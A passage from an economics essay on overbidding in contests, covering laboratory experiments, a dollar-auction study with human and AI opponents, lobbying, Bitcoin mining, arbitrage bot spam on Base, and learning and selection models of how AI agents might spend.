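In many experiments, people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. This bias doesn't necessarily make people overbid, even when they have several rivals and therefore a small chance of winning, because the size of a bid depends on how much another unit seems to improve the odds. A person can overestimate a 25 percent chance and still underestimate the value of raising it.

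Under a standard estimate of how people distort probabilities, two contestants should each bid 13 percent of the prize, compared with 25 percent in the equilibrium without distortion. Four contestants competing for a prize of 120 should each bid about 13 instead of 22.5. The same formula predicts overbidding only with about a dozen contestants or more, and even with fifteen it raises bids only from about 6 to 7 percent of the prize. Because distorted probabilities lower predicted bids in small groups, something else must outweigh them when small groups overbid. Parco, Rapoport and Amaldoss therefore combined distorted probabilities with a utility of winning, and the combination fitted their subjects' behaviour well.

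Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, should lower bids because most contestants lose what they bid. Kong measured subjects' loss aversion and then had them compete in groups of three. The more loss-averse subjects bid less, as predicted, but people overbid at every level of loss aversion. The less loss-averse subjects should have bid 44 for a prize of 200, but they averaged 81. Risk aversion also helps to explain why some people bid less than others, but not why the average bid is so high.

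### Impulsive bidding

Testing explanations one at a time doesn't show which matters most. *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta, 2018) measured several possible causes of overbidding in the same subjects, using an eight-part experiment. Sheremeta found evidence for mistakes, systematic biases, utility of winning and concern for relative payoff, but impulsivity was the most important factor.

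The measure was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People can score low because they answer in haste or because they are bad at arithmetic, so the finding overlaps with the evidence on mistakes.

In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) ran all-pay auctions in which people bid either money or their own time. Average earnings were negative in both kinds of auction. Subjects with higher test scores made better decisions when bidding money, but not when bidding time.

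### What experience changes

Subjects usually bid less as an experiment goes on, but after 20 or 30 rounds average bids are typically still well above equilibrium. One reason is that subjects learn little from each round, because someone who bids far too much may win and feel vindicated, while someone who bids sensibly will usually lose. In several experiments people bid more after a win, as if luck in one round carried over to the next.

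Better information reduces overbidding, though slowly. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton told subjects what everyone in their group had bid, and overbidding fell over 60 rounds. Discussing the decision also reduces overbidding. When Sheremeta and Zhang had pairs of subjects agree on a single bid, the pairs bid about 33 on average, which was 25 percent less than the individual average of 43.8 but still above the equilibrium of 22.5.

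Experience may help least in contests that unfold in stages. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee cite experiments with a tug-of-war and with a game of repeated attacks on a defender, in which the gap between actual and predicted effort did not shrink over time.

### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known contest of this kind in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay. Two people who start by bidding a few cents can end up bidding more than a dollar each.

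*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) explains the trap with a prize of 100 points and bids that rise in steps of 5. Suppose your rival has bid 100 and you have bid 95. If you stop, you lose 95, but if you bid 105 and win, you lose only 5. Your rival then faces the same choice, and the bidding moves further above the value of the prize.

The 95 is a sunk cost because you have to pay it whatever you do next. Raising your bid from 95 to 105 adds 10 to what you pay and wins you 100 if your rival gives up, so it is worth doing if the chance of that is more than 10 percent. As in the war of attrition, the calculation is the same when the bids are 195 and 200, so a bidder who reasons well may still keep raising.

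People can also keep bidding because they have already spent a lot, a pattern called the sunk-cost effect. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports possible evidence for it from a contest with two rounds of bidding. In equilibrium, a player's total bid should never exceed the prize, but it did about 10 percent of the time. Total bids of zero were also much more common than predicted.

### Bidding against a machine

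Ferraz and Houf used a version of the dollar auction to test whether people compete differently when they think their opponent is a machine. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain and formed 1,033 pairs, some of two people and others of one person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. Either player could raise at any time, only the player who was behind could stop, and both paid their own final bids.

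Half of the pairs had an average closing price (the higher of the two final bids) of 50 or less, so the two players in a typical pair together spent no more than the prize was worth. But 14 percent of pairs had an average closing price above 100, and almost 4 percent averaged 200 or more. The payment rules may have contributed to these extreme cases. A participant who ended with a negative balance received no bonus but owed nothing, so someone already far behind had little reason to stop.

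The researchers varied what they told participants separately from whom the participants actually faced, and everything they told them was true. Some learned that their opponent was of a certain type, others that it was one of two types with equal probability, and others nothing. With the actual opponent held constant, naming a type as certain or possible changed the median price as follows:

| Type of opponent named | Change in median price, in points |
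|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 (not significant) |
| "An AI", with no further detail | −3.2 (not significant) |

Calling the opponent "an AI" had no detectable effect, so people did not simply compete less against machines. The effect of the human label did not come from convincing participants that they faced a human, since 61 percent of those told this for certain guessed afterwards that they had faced an AI. However, Ferraz and Houf asked only at the end, so they don't know what participants believed while bidding.

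The labels mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead. For the typical participant, these raises made up more than half of what they added to the price. The dollar-auction trap does not explain them, because a leader has no higher bid to beat and pays more by raising. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people may feel more competitive when their opponent might be human, while pushing further ahead of a machine that plays optimally may seem futile. They assigned the labels to whole sessions instead of individuals, so other differences between sessions could explain part of the effect.

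### Which causes could affect artificial agents

Pleasure in winning, spite, impulsiveness and carelessness with gifts of money are human traits that an artificial agent need not have. If these traits cause most overbidding, the laboratory evidence gives little support to premise 3.

An agent's objective can still have the same effect as a human motive if it includes a bonus for winning or rewards rank. The agent's scoring rule is better evidence than any experiment on people for whether either of these causes of overbidding is present.

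Mistakes could affect any agent that cannot work out the best bid exactly or is still experimenting. In the extreme case, n agents each bid a random amount between zero and the value of the prize. Each spends half the prize on average, so D is n/2, which is 1 with two agents and 5 with ten. A spending cap can make random bidders underbid instead. With four agents and a prize of 120, they overbid on average if the cap is above 45 and underbid if it is below 45. More accurate agents would bid closer to equilibrium in both cases.

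Distorted probabilities and loss aversion could also occur in a machine, but in small contests they would make it spend less.

AI agents can also pick up human bidding habits by imitation, without any wish to win. Ferraz and Houf trained two agents on the bids of 206 human pairs. The people rarely managed to hold back together, and both players finished with a profit in only 28 pairs. The optimizing agent learned more from the decisions that had turned out well, but both agents still lost points over the 30 rounds in more than half of their matches. When a person faced one of these agents, both sides finished with a profit in only 5 percent of matches, compared with 15 percent for two people.

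## Field evidence from lobbying, cryptocurrency mining and arbitrage bots

In laboratory contests with four or more people, total spending usually exceeds the prize. Lobbyists and campaign donors, by contrast, seem to spend very little compared with the value of the government decisions they hope to influence, which makes politics the best field evidence against premise 2. Bitcoin miners and arbitrage bots, which compete by using computation, appear to spend a much larger share of what they can win.

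### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then spent about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, repeated the comparison for the 2000 elections. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion, and the federal government spent $2 trillion. Single industries showed the same gap:

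| Industry | Campaign contributions | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in procurement contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion in price supports |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | More than $5 billion over five years |

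The last column overstates some of the prizes. A defence contractor has to build the weapons, so its prize is only the profit above what it could earn elsewhere. Even if that profit were 5 percent of the contracts' value, the prize would be $6.7 billion and the contributions would be 0.2 percent of it.

Legal limits on donations do not explain the gap. Companies, unions and associations give through political action committees (PACs), which could donate up to $10,000 to a candidate per election cycle. Only 4 percent of PAC donations to congressional candidates were near that limit, and the average donation was $1,700. Four in ten of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC. If $192,000 could buy $5 billion, more firms should have started donating, and existing donors should have given more, until the return fell to a normal level.

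### Why political spending is low

One explanation is that donations change very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, the effect was statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because donors favour legislators who already agree with them.

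To deal with this problem, they compared the same legislators at different times. They used the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave members of the House between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 in corporate donations was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they followed individual legislators, the effect of donations disappeared.

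They concluded that most donors are not investing, and that political giving is closer to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in contributions averaging $115, and hardly any of these donors could have expected a personal return. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that the country spent on campaigns. Spending on presidential campaigns has also stayed at roughly the same share of national income since 1912. If donors were buying policy, that share should have grown as the government came to control more of the economy.

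This explanation fits donations better than lobbying. Energy companies and their associations spent $607.9 million lobbying the federal government in 2007 and 2008, about as much as all PACs in the country raised for the 2000 elections. Companies that pay for lobbying out of their own funds presumably expect something in return.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates the return from lobbying with a contest model. Kang tracked 538 energy policies through the bills of the 2007–2008 Congress, which enacted 45 of them. In the model, the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable industries each spend money to make a policy more or less likely to pass. If only one industry lobbies, it must spend at least $3 million to change the probability of passage by 1.2 percentage points. When industries lobby on opposite sides, they cancel out about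 a fifth of the direct effect of lobbying.

Lobbying still earns average returns of 137 to 152 percent because a policy is worth more than $500 million on average to an industry with a stake in it. Raising the probability of winning $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million.

The share of the prize that lobbyists dissipate therefore depends on what counts as the prize. The sector spends about $1.1 million on lobbying per policy, or roughly 0.2 percent of $500 million. In a two-sided Tullock contest, D would be that low only if the decisiveness r were about 0.005. But lobbying cannot win most of the $500 million, because other factors largely determine whether the policy passes. In the example above, an industry spends $3 million to gain $6 million, so it dissipates half of what its lobbying can win.

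Kang's results can't show whether firms spend more or less than the equilibrium amount. Disclosure reports give each firm's total spending on lobbying but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang worked out the missing amounts by assuming that every industry spends until another dollar would bring in only a dollar.

Other newer estimates suggest that lobbying has more influence. Kim (2019) used changes in congressional committee membership to isolate the effect of lobbying, and found that spending 10 percent more on lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3 percent. If a firm spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on lobbying, spending another 0.01 percent of revenue would raise its revenue by 3 percent. Although this is revenue rather than profit, a return that large would make Tullock's puzzle harder to explain, since firms should be spending far more.

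The economist Rode studied lobbying over a single large prize, the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–2010. He used a prediction market on the bill's chances to estimate how much the bill would change each firm's value. Firms with larger estimated changes spent more on lobbying, as a contest model predicts. So firms seem to respond to the size of the prize, even though they spend only a small fraction of it.

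Reported lobbying and donations also leave out less visible spending, such as the unneeded factories that firms in Krueger's account built to qualify for import licences. This hidden spending would have to be hundreds of times the reported amount to bring D close to 1 for the policies Kang studied.

### Bitcoin mining as a Tullock contest

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose payments are recorded in a shared ledger that no single organization runs. Computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments, known as a block. A miner combines the block with an arbitrary number, puts the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. The first miner to succeed receives newly created bitcoins and the fees attached to the payments, while the other miners get nothing for the electricity they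 used.

Each guess is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's chance of winning the next block equals its share of all the guesses. Mining is therefore a Tullock contest with r = 1. The network adjusts the target about every two weeks to keep the average time per block at ten minutes, so extra computing power affects who wins the bitcoins but not how many are issued.

The standard model can be extended to miners that pay different prices for electricity. Suppose a miner makes h guesses out of a total of H, each of its guesses costs c, and the reward is V:

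1. The miner's expected profit is V·h/H − c·h.
2. One more guess adds V·(H − h)/H² to its expected winnings.
3. The miner stops adding guesses when that gain equals c.
4. If s is the miner's share of the guesses, h/H, this condition becomes c·H = V(1 − s).
5. The miner therefore spends c·h = V·s(1 − s). It wins V·s on average, so it keeps V·s² as profit.

Adding up all the miners gives D = 1 − Σs², where Σs² is the sum of their squared shares. Ten equal miners dissipate 90 percent of the reward. One miner with 40 percent of the computing power and six with 10 percent each dissipate 78 percent. (Many miners join pools that share out their winnings. A pool counts as one contestant only if its operator decides how many machines the members run.)

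Bitcoin's mining reward has been 3.125 bitcoins per block since April 2024, or about 164,000 bitcoins a year. Every $10,000 in the price of a bitcoin therefore adds about $1.6 billion to the yearly prize, excluding transaction fees. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that the network used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the miners it surveyed paid a median of about $45 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity costs roughly $6.2 billion a year.

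When a bitcoin is worth $60,000, as it was for much of mid-2024, the yearly prize is $9.9 billion and miners spend 63 percent of it on electricity. At $100,000, the same electricity costs 38 percent of the prize. These percentages are minimum values for D because they leave out the cost of machines, buildings and staff. They also fall when the price of bitcoin jumps, because miners need time to buy and install more machines. Until then, the machines already running earn unusually high profits.

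If electricity were the only cost, more efficient chips would not save energy, because miners would make more guesses until they used as much power as before. A smaller reward should save energy, since spending is proportional to the reward's value, V. Bitcoin's rules halve the number of new coins per block about every four years, but a rise in the coin's price can cancel the effect.

The electricity miners use also helps protect the network. Reversing recent payments would generally take more computing power than all the honest miners have combined, so heavy spending by miners makes an attack expensive. However, how much they spend depends on the value of the reward, not on how much protection users need. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, has protected its ledger without mining since 2022.

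Mining supports premises 1, 2 and 4 for a contest in which effort is computation. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because people decide how many machines to buy and when to switch them off.

### How arbitrage bots compete

Arbitrage bots are a closer match for rival AI agents, because these programs send their own transactions to compete for the same profits. They trade on blockchains, shared ledgers like Bitcoin's. Ethereum and similar networks can also run programs, including automated exchanges where people swap digital tokens. A large trade on one exchange moves a token's price there away from its price elsewhere. The first bot to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one keeps the difference.

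Much of this trading takes place on rollups, which are faster, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum. Two of the largest, Base and OP Mainnet (also called Optimism), keep pending transactions private, so a bot can't see a trade that creates an opportunity until the network publishes the block containing it. By then, a rival may already have taken the profit.

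Bots therefore send transactions before they know whether there is a profitable trade to make. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) explains that when the network runs such a transaction, it checks prices on several exchanges, then trades if it finds a profit and stops if it doesn't. Either way, the network has to do the work of checking prices and the bot pays a fee. Researchers call these speculative transactions spam.

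Networks measure computation in units called gas. One bot that Flashbots examined sent about 350 failed transactions for every successful one and used 132 million gas per success. A simple trade through two exchanges can take as little as 200,000 gas. The bot made 12 cents in one successful transaction. If that was typical and the bot didn't lose money overall, each failure cost it at most about a thirtieth of a cent.

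*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) calculates how much rival bots should spend. In its model, an opportunity appears at a random moment during a short window, and the bots learn about it only when the window closes. The first transaction to arrive after that moment wins. A later transaction is more likely to come after the opportunity, but a bot that always waits until the end often loses to one that acts slightly earlier, so the bots have to choose their times at random.

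Suppose two bots compete for an opportunity worth $1 and each transaction costs 50 cents. Neither bot sends anything in the first half of the window, because a transaction sent then would win less than half the time even without a rival. By the end of the window, each bot has a 69 percent chance of having sent a transaction. Together they spend an average of 69 cents and win the same amount, which is less than the full $1 because sometimes no transaction arrives after the opportunity.

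When transactions are cheap, the bots claim almost every opportunity. At 1 cent per transaction, they send between 99 and 100 transactions on average for each $1 opportunity, so D is at least 0.99, even with only two bots. A bot without rivals could send one transaction at the end of the window and keep 99 cents.

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, reach almost the same result with a shorter derivation. Suppose S speculative transactions run in random order. The trade that creates the opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of S + 1 positions among them, and the bots miss the opportunity only if that trade comes last. Together they win S/(S + 1) of the opportunity on average, so each transaction earns an average of 1/(S + 1) of it. Bots keep adding transactions until that share equals the fee.

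With a $1 opportunity and a 1-cent fee, the bots stop at 99 transactions, having spent 99 cents. If the fee doubles, they stop at 49 and still spend 98 cents. Doubling the fee roughly halves the computation but leaves D almost unchanged, just as cheaper computing raised the number of chip-hours in a Tullock contest without changing D.

This second model assumes that free entry drives profit to zero, which may not be true of the market on Base. Flashbots traced where the bots sent their profits and found that two operators were behind more than 80 percent of the spam there. Operators with better software or faster connections might keep some of the prize.

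### What happened on Base

In March 2024 an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun made it much cheaper for rollups to record their data, and their fees dropped. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025), in *First-Spammed, First-Served*, found that the share of rollup transactions that failed rose from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent after the upgrade. On Ethereum itself, the share was about 1 percent. Around 80 percent of the failures on rollups were attempted token swaps. Bots could have offered higher fees for an earlier place in the queue, but usually sent duplicate transactions instead. On the fastest networks, a higher fee often doesn't help because a rival's transaction has already run.

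Base also raised its capacity in steps after the upgrade. Wang and colleagues report that the gas used by spam grew 184-fold between the upgrade and its peak in June 2025, while all other gas grew 11.4-fold. Part of the difference is due to spam's low starting point. Spam's share of all gas, which is easier to interpret, peaked at more than 50 percent in early 2025.

Flashbots found that Base processed 15 million gas per second in November 2024, of which 12 million was not spam. Over the next four months, the total rose by 11 million, but the non-spam part barely changed. Other users' share of new capacity began to recover after February 2025, when speculative token trading cooled. Wang and colleagues estimate that spam took about half of the capacity Base added from the upgrade through early 2025, so spam's share was unusually large in the four months Flashbots chose.

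In February 2025, bots used about 56 percent of the gas on Base but paid 14 percent of the fees. On OP Mainnet, they used about 57 percent of the gas and paid about 9 percent of the fees. Flashbots, which develops trading infrastructure, published these figures to argue for its own remedy, an auction in which bots bid openly for a place in the queue. Wang and colleagues, who work at two universities and a blockchain developer, also found that spam used more than half of all gas at its peak, though their method of identifying spam builds on Flashbots' work.

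On 18 June 2025, Base cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas. In the next 30 days, spam used 34 percent less gas than in the 30 days before, and other transactions used 24 percent less, so spam's share of gas use fell from 37 to 34 percent. Across 912 days of data, a 1 percent higher capacity target was associated with 1.64 percent more spam gas.

Neither result proves that capacity causes spam. Base raised the target when it expected more demand, and busy markets create more opportunities for arbitrage. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, point to two other changes around the time of the June cut. A boom in AI-related tokens was fading, which probably helps explain why the number of active bots that scan many exchanges fell from 309 a week in mid-June to 125 in early July. On 7 July, within the 30-day comparison period, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide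 each two-second block into slices of a fifth of a second.

In December 2025, Base set a minimum gas price and then raised it four times. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each step with an equally long period before it. (A gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency.)

| Start of step | Minimum price per gas, in gwei | Change in spam gas | Change in other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
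| 5 December | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 23 January | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 3 February | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 20 February | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

Across all these steps, spam's share of gas fell from 27 to about 10 percent, and was mostly below 10 percent from March to June 2026. The first two steps fit the theory well. Spam fell sharply while other activity grew, so a general slump in trading can't explain the drop.

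The third and fourth steps fit only if the prize also grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices created more opportunities. If bots pay the minimum price and everything else stays the same, doubling it should halve spam. For spam to double instead, the opportunities would have had to become four times as valuable, which is a large change from one 11-day period to the next. The minimum may also have still been too low to matter, because congestion had already pushed the market price above it.

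Arbitrum, a rival rollup that also auctions early access, doubled its minimum fee on 9 January 2026. Over the following 90 days, the gas used by spam fell by 23 percent and other gas use fell by 16 percent. In February, spam briefly rose above its level before the increase, when three short-lived bot contracts produced 45 percent of it. Comparing only the first few weeks would have suggested that the higher fee had no effect.

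### Losing a race or finding nothing

A failed transaction may mean a rival got to the opportunity first, or that none existed. To tell these apart, Wu and Öz examined how bots on Base found their trades between June 2025 and February 2026. Some bots chose a route through particular exchanges in advance and traded at once. Others chose a route but checked its prices before trading. A third group scanned many exchanges during the transaction and then picked a route.

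| How the bot finds a trade | Successful trades | Failed transactions | Failures per success | Share of Base's gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route chosen in advance | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 3 | 1.5% |
| Chosen route, prices checked first | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 3 | 0.8% |
| Scans many exchanges | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 192 | 20.0% |

The scanning bots made 23 percent of the successful trades and sent 95 percent of the failed transactions. Almost all their failures were probes, which read prices and stopped without trying to trade. Most spam on Base therefore comes from bots searching for opportunities, not from bots competing for one they have all found.

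Searching can still be part of the contest. A bot with rivals has to keep checking because checking more often improves its chance of being first, whereas a bot with no rivals could wait for the published block and then take the profit. The gas figures don't show how much a lone bot would probe, so it's unclear from them how much gas is spent because of rivalry and how much because bots don't know where the opportunities are.

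Wu and Öz's sorting of the failures is also somewhat uncertain. A failed transaction often doesn't reveal its intended route, so they classified each bot by a sample of its successful trades in a given week and assumed that its failures worked the same way. Öz works at Flashbots, and Wu did part of the research as an intern there.

Flashblocks made transactions that scan many exchanges harder to fit into the small early slices of a block, because they use a lot of gas. The number of active scanning bots fell from 782 in the four weeks before Flashblocks was introduced to 157 in the four weeks after. Yet their failed transactions rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the remaining bots each sent about four times as many per week.

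This matches the timing model, which predicts that when transactions are cheap, total spending stays close to the value of the opportunities no matter how many bots compete for them. Spam's share of gas later fell, however, when a few of the most active bots stopped or scaled down.

New bots appear quickly when the prize grows. In September 2025, two newly launched tokens created a burst of opportunities, and 504 scanning bots were active over four weeks. Of those, 464 appeared only in that period and sent 105.7 million failed transactions. Some may have had the same owner, since operators often spread their activity over several contracts. But entry was clearly cheap, as premise 2 requires for a few contestants to become many.

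The minimum gas price removed a different kind of bot than Flashblocks did. As Base raised the minimum, scanning bots fell from 22 to 8 percent of all active bots, but the survivors did not scan fewer exchanges. Bots tended to disappear if they made many attempts per success and their successful trades were small. Some bots with just as many attempts per success survived because their trades were large enough to cover the cost of their failed attempts.

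### Money, energy and capacity

A single dissipation ratio can't rank these three cases because their figures measure different things. Lobbying reports and campaign accounts record spending, part of which is a real cost and part of which is probably a transfer to well-connected lobbyists who can charge more than they would earn in another job. Estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use measure a real cost, but they leave out the machines, and the ratio also depends on Bitcoin's volatile price.

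Gas measures how much capacity a transaction uses. A bot's fee goes largely to the operator that orders transactions, which makes much of it a transfer rather than a loss to society. The resources wasted are the computing needed to process failed transactions and the capacity they take from other users. Mazorra and colleagues note that spam brings the operator both revenue and costs, and can delay or crowd out useful transactions. It is therefore unclear whether an operator gains by reducing spam.

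Some of the burden falls on parties outside the contest that receive none of the fees. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger has to process the failed transactions. Etherscan, a service for looking up blockchain records, announced that it would end free automated access to its data for Base. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan and similar services blamed the expense of handling so many transactions.

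The formula for D leaves out these costs because it counts only what the contestants spend. Bots that spend $1 in fees to win $1 have a D of 1, but if processing their transactions costs everyone else another 50 cents, the contest has used up more than the $1 in fees. AI agents could also use up more than they spend wherever they pay less for computing than it costs to supply, such as under a flat-rate subscription.

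## What learning and selection do to spending

An agent without human motives spends whatever its training or selection has favoured. In theory, an agent that learns from its own payoff should end up near the equilibrium amount, while one that survives by beating its rivals should spend more. Agents that meet repeatedly may learn to limit their spending.

### Learning from one's own payoff

Real agents rarely have the information to calculate an equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) points out that agents don't know their rivals' costs or valuations, so they have to learn from experience.

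The simplest model of learning is best-response dynamics. Agents take turns, and each switches to the effort that would earn it the most if its rivals' efforts stayed the same. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, that effort is √(VY) − Y, where V is the prize and Y is the rivals' total effort. Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100 and A starts at 4. B responds with 16, A with 24 and B with 24.99, which brings them close to the equilibrium of 25 each.

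*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) proved that two equal agents always converge this quickly. The number of steps they need to get within an error of ε is proportional to log log(1/ε), so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each move. Three or more equal agents, moving one at a time in random order, need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extended the convergence result to equal agents for whom each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. With a constant cost per unit, these theorems cover only r up to 1.

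If agents value the prize unequally, their spending may never settle. When A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 10, A spends 8.3 and B spends 0.8 in equilibrium. But if A starts at 1, B responds with 2.2, and A then raises its spending to 12.5. B can't profit against that, so it drops out. With no rival left, A cuts its spending back to 1 and the cycle begins again. At r = 1, the equilibrium becomes unstable once one agent values the prize more than about 5.8 times as much as the other.

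Such cycles depend on agents jumping straight to their best response. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, studied agents that move towards it gradually, as a Bitcoin miner does by buying machines over several months. However unequal these agents are, they come within ε of equilibrium in a time proportional to log(1/ε). The proof shows that the agents' total regret, meaning the sum of how much more each could earn by switching to its best response, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

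How small the steps must be depends on how many agents adjust at once. Suppose ten agents compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 8, slightly less than the equilibrium amount of 9. If all ten switch to their best response together, each spends 12.9. Each agent's rivals now spend more than 100 in total, so all ten drop to zero. If agents spend 1 when they see no active rival, each then cycles through spending 1, 21 and 0. Total spending peaks at 210 but averages 73, compared with 90 in equilibrium. Copies of one model that react to the same signal at the same moment could overshoot in this way. If each agent instead moves only a tenth of the way to its best response at every step, its distance from equilibrium roughly halves each time.

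Agents can also take smaller steps by responding to the average of their rivals' past spending, which economists call fictitious play. Each new round changes that average less than the one before. Elkind and colleagues proved that fictitious play converges for any number of agents, equal or not, if every agent must spend at least a small positive amount.

Agents that learn by different rules may not converge. Simulations in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) suggest this for a similar contest, in which bidders divide a resource in proportion to their bids. The convergence proofs for Tullock contests also assume that agents know how much their rivals spend. An AI agent may usually know only its own effort and whether it won, a case that Elkind and colleagues list as unexplored.

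### Learning in all-pay auctions

Best-response dynamics can't settle in an all-pay auction between agents that know each other's valuations. With a $100 prize and whole-dollar bids, two agents outbid each other by a dollar at a time until one bids $99. The other then drops to zero, the leader cuts its bid to $1, and they start outbidding each other again. Over a full cycle, the two bids total $99 on average, almost the same as in equilibrium.

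More sophisticated learners give a similar result. Over many rounds, a no-regret algorithm earns on average at least as much as the best single bid would have. Two-player contests are equivalent to zero-sum games, because adding the rival's spending to an agent's payoff doesn't affect its best choice, and the two adjusted payoffs add up to V. In zero-sum games, the average behaviour of no-regret learners approaches equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) shows that for a broad class of these algorithms, behaviour still oscillates from one round to the next. Two equal agents would therefore together spend nearly the full value of the prize on average, even as their bids kept oscillating.

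Learning is easier to predict when each agent knows only its own valuation, because each valuation then has a single equilibrium bid. Suppose two agents' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, an agent that values the prize at v bids v²/200, so an agent that values it at 80 bids 32. Together the two agents spend about 33 on average, half the winner's average valuation.

Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, proved that an agent gets close to this equilibrium if it trains by self-play, assuming that its rivals bid exactly as it does. In ordinary first-price auctions, by contrast, they could not rule out that no-regret learners settle on low bids that benefit them all. In simulations, Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, found that learning algorithms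 closely approximated the known equilibria of both all-pay auctions and Tullock contests, although no theorem guaranteed that they would.

So premise 3 is roughly true for agents that learn from their own payoff, but nothing in these results suggests that they would regularly overbid.

### Selection for beating rivals

An agent that maximizes relative payoff, its own payoff minus its rivals' average, behaves as if the prize were larger than it is:

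1. Let p be the agent's chance of winning, x its effort and Y its rivals' total effort.
2. Its own expected payoff is pV − x, and its rivals' average is [(1 − p)V − Y]/(n − 1).
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives p·nV/(n − 1) − x + (Y − V)/(n − 1).
4. The agent's choice does not affect the last term. It therefore acts like an agent that maximizes its own payoff for a prize of nV/(n − 1).
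5. Putting this larger prize into the equilibrium formula x = r(n − 1)V/n² gives x = rV/n, so the n agents together spend rV.

With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two such agents spend 50 each, or 100 in total, while two agents that maximize their own payoff spend 50 in total. The first pair spends more because winning the prize also keeps it from a rival. This matters less when there are many rivals, because one rival's loss then lowers their average payoff only slightly. Twenty such agents spend 100 in total, compared with 95 for twenty agents that maximize their own payoff.

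The result holds for r up to n/(n − 1), so total spending can exceed the prize. At r = 1.5, two agents spend 75 each and both lose 25 on average. An agent that dropped out would avoid that loss, but its rival would win the prize for 75 and finish 25 ahead of it. If both stay in, their average payoffs are equal. *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) links this behaviour to ordinary equilibrium in contests where the losers pay for the winner's prize.

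Selection can produce such agents even if nobody gives them a relative objective. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy can't do better than the rest. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer adapted this idea to small populations, where one newcomer noticeably affects everyone else's payoff. Suppose two agents each spend 25 on a prize of 100 and earn 25. If one raises its spending to 30, its own payoff falls to 24.5, but its rival's falls to 20.5. A process that keeps the higher earner will keep the agent that spends more, even though both now earn less than before.

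*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2004) showed that the stable effort is rV/n, the same as for relative-payoff maximizers. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) added a cost of entry. Selection then favours agents that enter more often and spend more, and total spending, including entry costs, can exceed the prize even when r is below 1.

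These results depend heavily on population size. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) gives the stable effort as N/(N − 1) times the ordinary equilibrium effort when contestants are drawn at random from a population of N. For pairs competing for a prize of 100 at r = 1, total spending is 100 in a population of two, 56 in a population of ten and 50.5 in a population of a hundred. Spending falls as the population grows because hurting one rival barely improves an agent's standing among the rest.

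Sano (2009) argues in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* that the usual explanation for evolutionary stability, in which contestants copy whoever earns the most, is implausible when copying leads them to lose money. People who were losing money would quit. Programs that a developer copies and deletes can't quit, so the objection applies to them only if their owners stop paying for them.

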